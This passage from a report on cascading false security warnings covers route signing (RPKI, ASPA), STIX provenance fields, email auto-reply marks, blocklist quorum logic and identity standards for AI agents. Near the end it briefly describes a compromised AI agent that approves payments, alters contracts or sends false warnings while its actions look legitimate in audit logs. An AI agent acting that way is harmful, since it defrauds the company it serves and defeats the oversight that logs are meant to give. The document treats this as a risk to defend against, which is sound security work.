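The question about observations matters most for cascades. A copied warning can come from an honest sender and arrive unaltered without adding any evidence.

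### Checking return addresses

The sender of an internet packet fills in its return address and can enter a false one. The sender's network operator is best placed to detect this, because it knows which addresses it has assigned to each customer, and it can drop any packet whose return address belongs to somebody else. Engineers have recommended this check since 1998, and it would have stopped the forged traffic behind the false complaints against Tor relays. Operators have a weak incentive to run the check, because it mainly protects other people.

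CAIDA, an internet research group in California, offers a program to test whether a network lets forged packets out. Between 15 and 18 October 2026, it recorded about 120 tests in which a packet with a forged public source address got through, from networks in more than 20 countries. In about nine in ten of these tests, forged packets with private addresses, which are never valid on the public internet, did not get through. Many of the networks therefore seem to remove only packets whose source address is obviously false. CAIDA's list appears to include only failed tests, so it does not show how common failure is.

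Without waiting for other networks to improve, a defender can reduce the risk of reporting a false address by reporting an address only after completing a connection with it. A sender using a false address does not normally receive the reply it needs to complete the connection. This rule would miss attacks that need no reply, such as floods of unwanted traffic. It can also fail if an attacker diverts traffic meant for somebody else's addresses and so receives the replies.

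### Signing routes

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) makes such diversions harder. It relies on digital signatures, which let anyone with the signer's public key check who signed a record and whether it has been changed since. The holder of a block of addresses signs a record that names the network allowed to announce the block. Other networks download these records, and their routers can reject an announcement that names a different network as the origin.

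At the end of 2025 there were 344,209 of these records, 23 per cent more than a year earlier, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). They covered about 1.8 billion IPv4 addresses. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, a post by a company that sells address data, puts coverage at about two thirds of routes. A route counts as covered if a record exists for it, but the record protects traffic only where routers check it.

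The records also leave a gap because they cover only the origin of a route. In an example from APNIC (2026), an attacker's network falsely claims to be directly connected to the network that holds the addresses. The false route passes the check because its origin is correct, and routers may prefer it because it looks shorter than the real one.

A newer record, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), addresses this by letting a network sign a list of the providers that carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. In the example, the attacker's network is not on the victim's list, so a router that checks ASPA records can reject the route. The attacker could add one of the victim's real providers to the false path, but this makes the path longer, so other routers are less likely to choose it.

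ASPA records also help to catch route leaks. According to APNIC, a network that does not check the records may accept a leaked route and pass it on, but the next network can still check the path and reject it. If warnings carried similar records, a recipient that checked them could stop a false warning even after several companies had relayed it without checking.

ASPA is still at an early stage. During 2025 the number of networks with an ASPA record rose from 87 to 556, or about 0.5 per cent of all networks. By mid-February 2026 there were more than 1,000 records, according to alexband (2026), who works on Routinator, a program that checks them. Three of the five regional address registries supported ASPA by July, and APNIC expected the other two to follow by the end of the year, but it had seen few networks checking the records. The specification, *A Profile for Autonomous System Provider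 Authorization* (Snijders, Azimov and colleagues, 2026), was still a draft in July.

### Recording authors, confidence and expiry

Signed routes establish who may announce an address, but a security warning also makes a claim about what somebody did. Many organisations exchange such claims in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format from the standards body OASIS. In version 2.1, a pattern to watch for, such as a suspicious address, is called an indicator. Its author can fill in several fields that bear on provenance:

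| Field | What it contains | If the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `created_by_ref` | A reference to the author | The source is undefined |
| `confidence` | The author's confidence, from 0 to 100 | The confidence is unspecified |
| `valid_from` | When the indicator becomes valid | The author may not leave it out |
| `valid_until` | When it stops being valid | It has no end date |
| `revoked` | Whether the author has withdrawn it | It still stands |

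An author can also link an indicator to the observations behind it, or mark it as derived from another indicator. These links are optional, as are the author and end date, so a correctly formatted warning can arrive with no author, evidence or end date. The core format has no signature field, so if a company changed a partner's confidence score from 30 to 90 before passing the indicator on, the recipient could not detect the change from the indicator alone.

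Only the original author may revise or withdraw an indicator. This prevents one company from cancelling another's warning. But if a company republishes the warning as its own, the copy has a new author, so the original author's withdrawal does not remove it. Unless the copy has an end date or a link to the original, it can become a self-sustaining fault. The confidence score can mislead too, because a warning with a score of 60 is no more likely to be true after three companies republish it.

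### Why automatic email replies carry a mark

Since 2004, email has had a standard way to stop programs from reacting to one another. Suppose two colleagues are on holiday and each has a program that answers every message. The first automatic reply triggers a second, which triggers a third, and the exchange never ends. In a worse case, a self-amplifying cascade that programmers call "sorcerer's apprentice mode", one message causes several more, and each of these triggers the same fault again.

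*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), also known as RFC 3834, introduced a header field called `Auto-Submitted` to mark automatic messages. A program that answers a message sets the field to `auto-replied`. A program that sends an unprompted message, such as a nightly status report, sets it to `auto-generated`. Automatic responders should not answer a message with either value.

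Moore also recommended that each message cause a reply to at most one address, and that an absence notice go to the same sender no more than once every seven days. In the branching model, the first rule limits k to 1 and the mark reduces q. If half of all responders ignored the mark, R would be 0.5. Two programs that both ignored it could still answer each other endlessly, but the seven-day limit would hold each to one notice a week.

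The mark works without a signature because most developers have no reason to make their programs leave it out. It does not stop an attacker, and Moore acknowledged that a forged return address could still direct replies at an innocent person.

Automated defenders could use a similar mark to separate warnings based on the sender's own observations from derived warnings, which are based on somebody else's. A company that receives a derived warning might block an address for an hour but not issue a new report. The rule would have to be looser than the one for email, because ignoring a holiday notice does no harm, whereas a derived warning may be the first news of a real attack. Root-cause notices in routing serve the same purpose by letting a router recognise several messages as effects of one failure.

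### Three lists and one sensor

Suppose a company disconnects a supplier's mail server only if three separate sources have reported it. Three blocklists name the server's address, so a program that merely counted lists would disconnect it. Their records show the following:

| List | Basis for the entry | Date of entry | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sensor 12 received spam from the address on 3 March | 3 March | 10 March |
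| B | A copy of list A's entry | 5 March | 12 March |
| C | The same observation, bought from the operator of sensor 12 | 6 March | 13 March |

The program traces each entry back until it reaches an observation. List A's entry came directly from sensor 12, list B's came through list A, and list C's came through the sensor's operator. All three rest on what that sensor recorded on 3 March, so they should count as one source towards the quorum, and the company leaves the server connected.

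If sensor 12 wrongly reports 5 per cent of harmless senders and the other lists always repeat its reports, all three lists will name 5 per cent of harmless senders. Three sensors with the same error rate but independent errors would all report the same harmless sender in only 0.0125 per cent of cases, a rate 400 times lower.

The records also help with expiry. Nobody has observed anything since 3 March, so the program should treat all three entries as expiring on 10 March, whatever dates the copies give. If the sensor's operator later finds that the spam had a forged sender and withdraws the observation, the company can discard the three entries together. Without the records, the supplier might have to persuade each list's operator separately to remove its entry.

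This only works if everyone who copies an entry keeps the link to its source. If list B had presented the entry as its own observation, the program would have counted two sources. A program could refuse to count any entry that lacks this link, but it would ignore some lists that have good evidence and sound reasons for secrecy.

Antivirus companies could use such records too. When a file came back to the same vendor in Galloway and colleagues' experiment, the vendor could have seen from an attached record that it was looking at the result of its own earlier work.

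### What a signature cannot prove

A signature on a warning shows which company issued it and that nobody has changed it, but not that the warning is true. An honest company can still mistake a supplier for an attacker. A mistake in an authentic record can also spread widely. If an address holder names the wrong network in an RPKI record, every router that enforces the record will reject the correct route.

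Signatures also make a compromised source more harmful, because recipients have good reason to trust it. Suppose companies act on 2 per cent of false warnings from strangers but on 30 per cent of those signed by a known partner. If each harmful response reaches 20 companies, R rises from 0.4 to 6. These numbers are illustrative. Signatures could increase q, which provenance is supposed to reduce, if they led recipients to stop checking the evidence.

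The routing community has begun to limit how much damage a trusted source can do. Trust in RPKI starts with the regional registries, so a faulty or compromised registry could sign for addresses outside its control. *Routing Security SIG at APRICOT 2026, Jakarta, Indonesia*, a meeting report from the routing security initiative MANRS, describes new mechanisms to prevent this. Partners that exchange warnings could set similar limits, for example by accepting a company's signed reports about attacks on its own network but not its claims about attacks elsewhere. Signatures do make recovery easier, because once a company discovers that somebody has stolen its signing key, recipients can find and discard everything signed with that key since the theft.

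Many blocklists depend on decoy mailboxes, and an operator that published the messages it received to make its list more trustworthy could reveal which mailboxes were decoys. Even an exact time of arrival might give a decoy away. Spammers could then avoid the decoys, and attackers could poison the list more easily by sending false evidence straight to them.

An operator could instead give each sensor a permanent code number. A recipient could then see that two entries came from sensor 12 without learning where it was. Every list that used the sensor would need the same number for it, and a dishonest operator could invent numbers to make one observation look like several. A trusted auditor might check the numbers against the real sensors. MANRS reports that researchers at Tsinghua University have proposed a similar arrangement for routing, in which networks give encrypted details of their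 business relationships to trusted validators instead of publishing them. But companies would have to trust the auditor, and a breach at the auditor could expose many operators' sensors at once.

### Identity and authority for AI agents

When an AI agent sends a warning, the recipient needs to know which agent sent it and on whose authority. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency in August 2026, describes common practices that hide both. Some people share their passwords with agents, so the logs cannot separate the agent's actions from the person's. Others give agents long-lived access tokens that work for anyone who obtains them.

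A record of delegated authority would show who allowed each agent to act. Suppose a security analyst allows an agent to block addresses and report them to partners. The company's identity system gives the agent a token that names the analyst and the agent, lists the permitted actions and expires within the hour. If the agent asks a second agent to send a report, the second agent receives a token that permits only that. The company can then trace the report through both agents to the analyst, and it can cancel the second agent's token without stopping the first agent.

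Some parts of this already exist. NIST points to OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, which gives programs their own cryptographic identities. An extension to OAuth makes a stolen token less useful by requiring the sender to prove it also holds a secret key. Standards for passing authority along a chain of agents, and narrowing it at each step, are still emerging. Companies are also selling products. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) covers Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring of their identity, authority and access.

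NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The most relevant document is a concept paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a demonstration that would link an agent's actions to its identity and to the person it acts for, and track the provenance of prompts and other data the agent receives. One possible test case is an agent that analyses security information and takes or recommends action.

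*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), respondents to NIST's consultations broadly agreed that its existing identity guidelines were a good foundation but incomplete for agents. NIST has since published a summary of the comments, the August post and, in October, a second post on design tenets for agent identity systems (Booth, 2026). In September it also finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). The demonstration was still only planned in November, and the project page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as soliciting comments.

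The first phase would not cover the hardest case for cascades, which is agents from untrusted outside sources. Booth and colleagues limit it to agents inside an enterprise and leave outside agents for possible later work. A company could use the results to trace a report that its own agent had sent, but a hosting company would still have trouble checking an abuse report from a stranger's agent. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

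Standards groups are working on several designs. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares three drafts: AIMS, which comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, and two designs that are both named AAuth, one a separate protocol and the other an extension of OAuth. Flanagan treats an agent's identity and the evidence for its decisions as separate functions. This distinction is useful for defenders because an agent with a valid identity and full authority to send reports can still send a false one.

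A compromised agent can be especially hard to notice. The trade publication Enterprise Security Tech highlights a warning in the six national agencies' guidance that such an agent may approve payments or alter contracts while its actions look legitimate in the audit logs. Its warnings to partners could look legitimate too, because the log would correctly show an authorised agent doing what its token allowed.

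Tracing evidence through agents has so far worked mainly in experiments. Xie and colleagues tested a claim-tracking program on agents within a single system, where it had access to every message. Between companies, each agent's warning would have to carry its own list of sources. Ordinary software should compile that list, because an agent that misunderstood a report might also misstate the report's source.

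Such a list may include too much. An agent might read 40 reports before issuing a warning, and nobody may be able to tell which of them led to the warning. If another company's agent had read one of the same reports, a cautious quorum could not count the two warnings as separate from the lists alone, but it could if each company also attached an observation from its own network.
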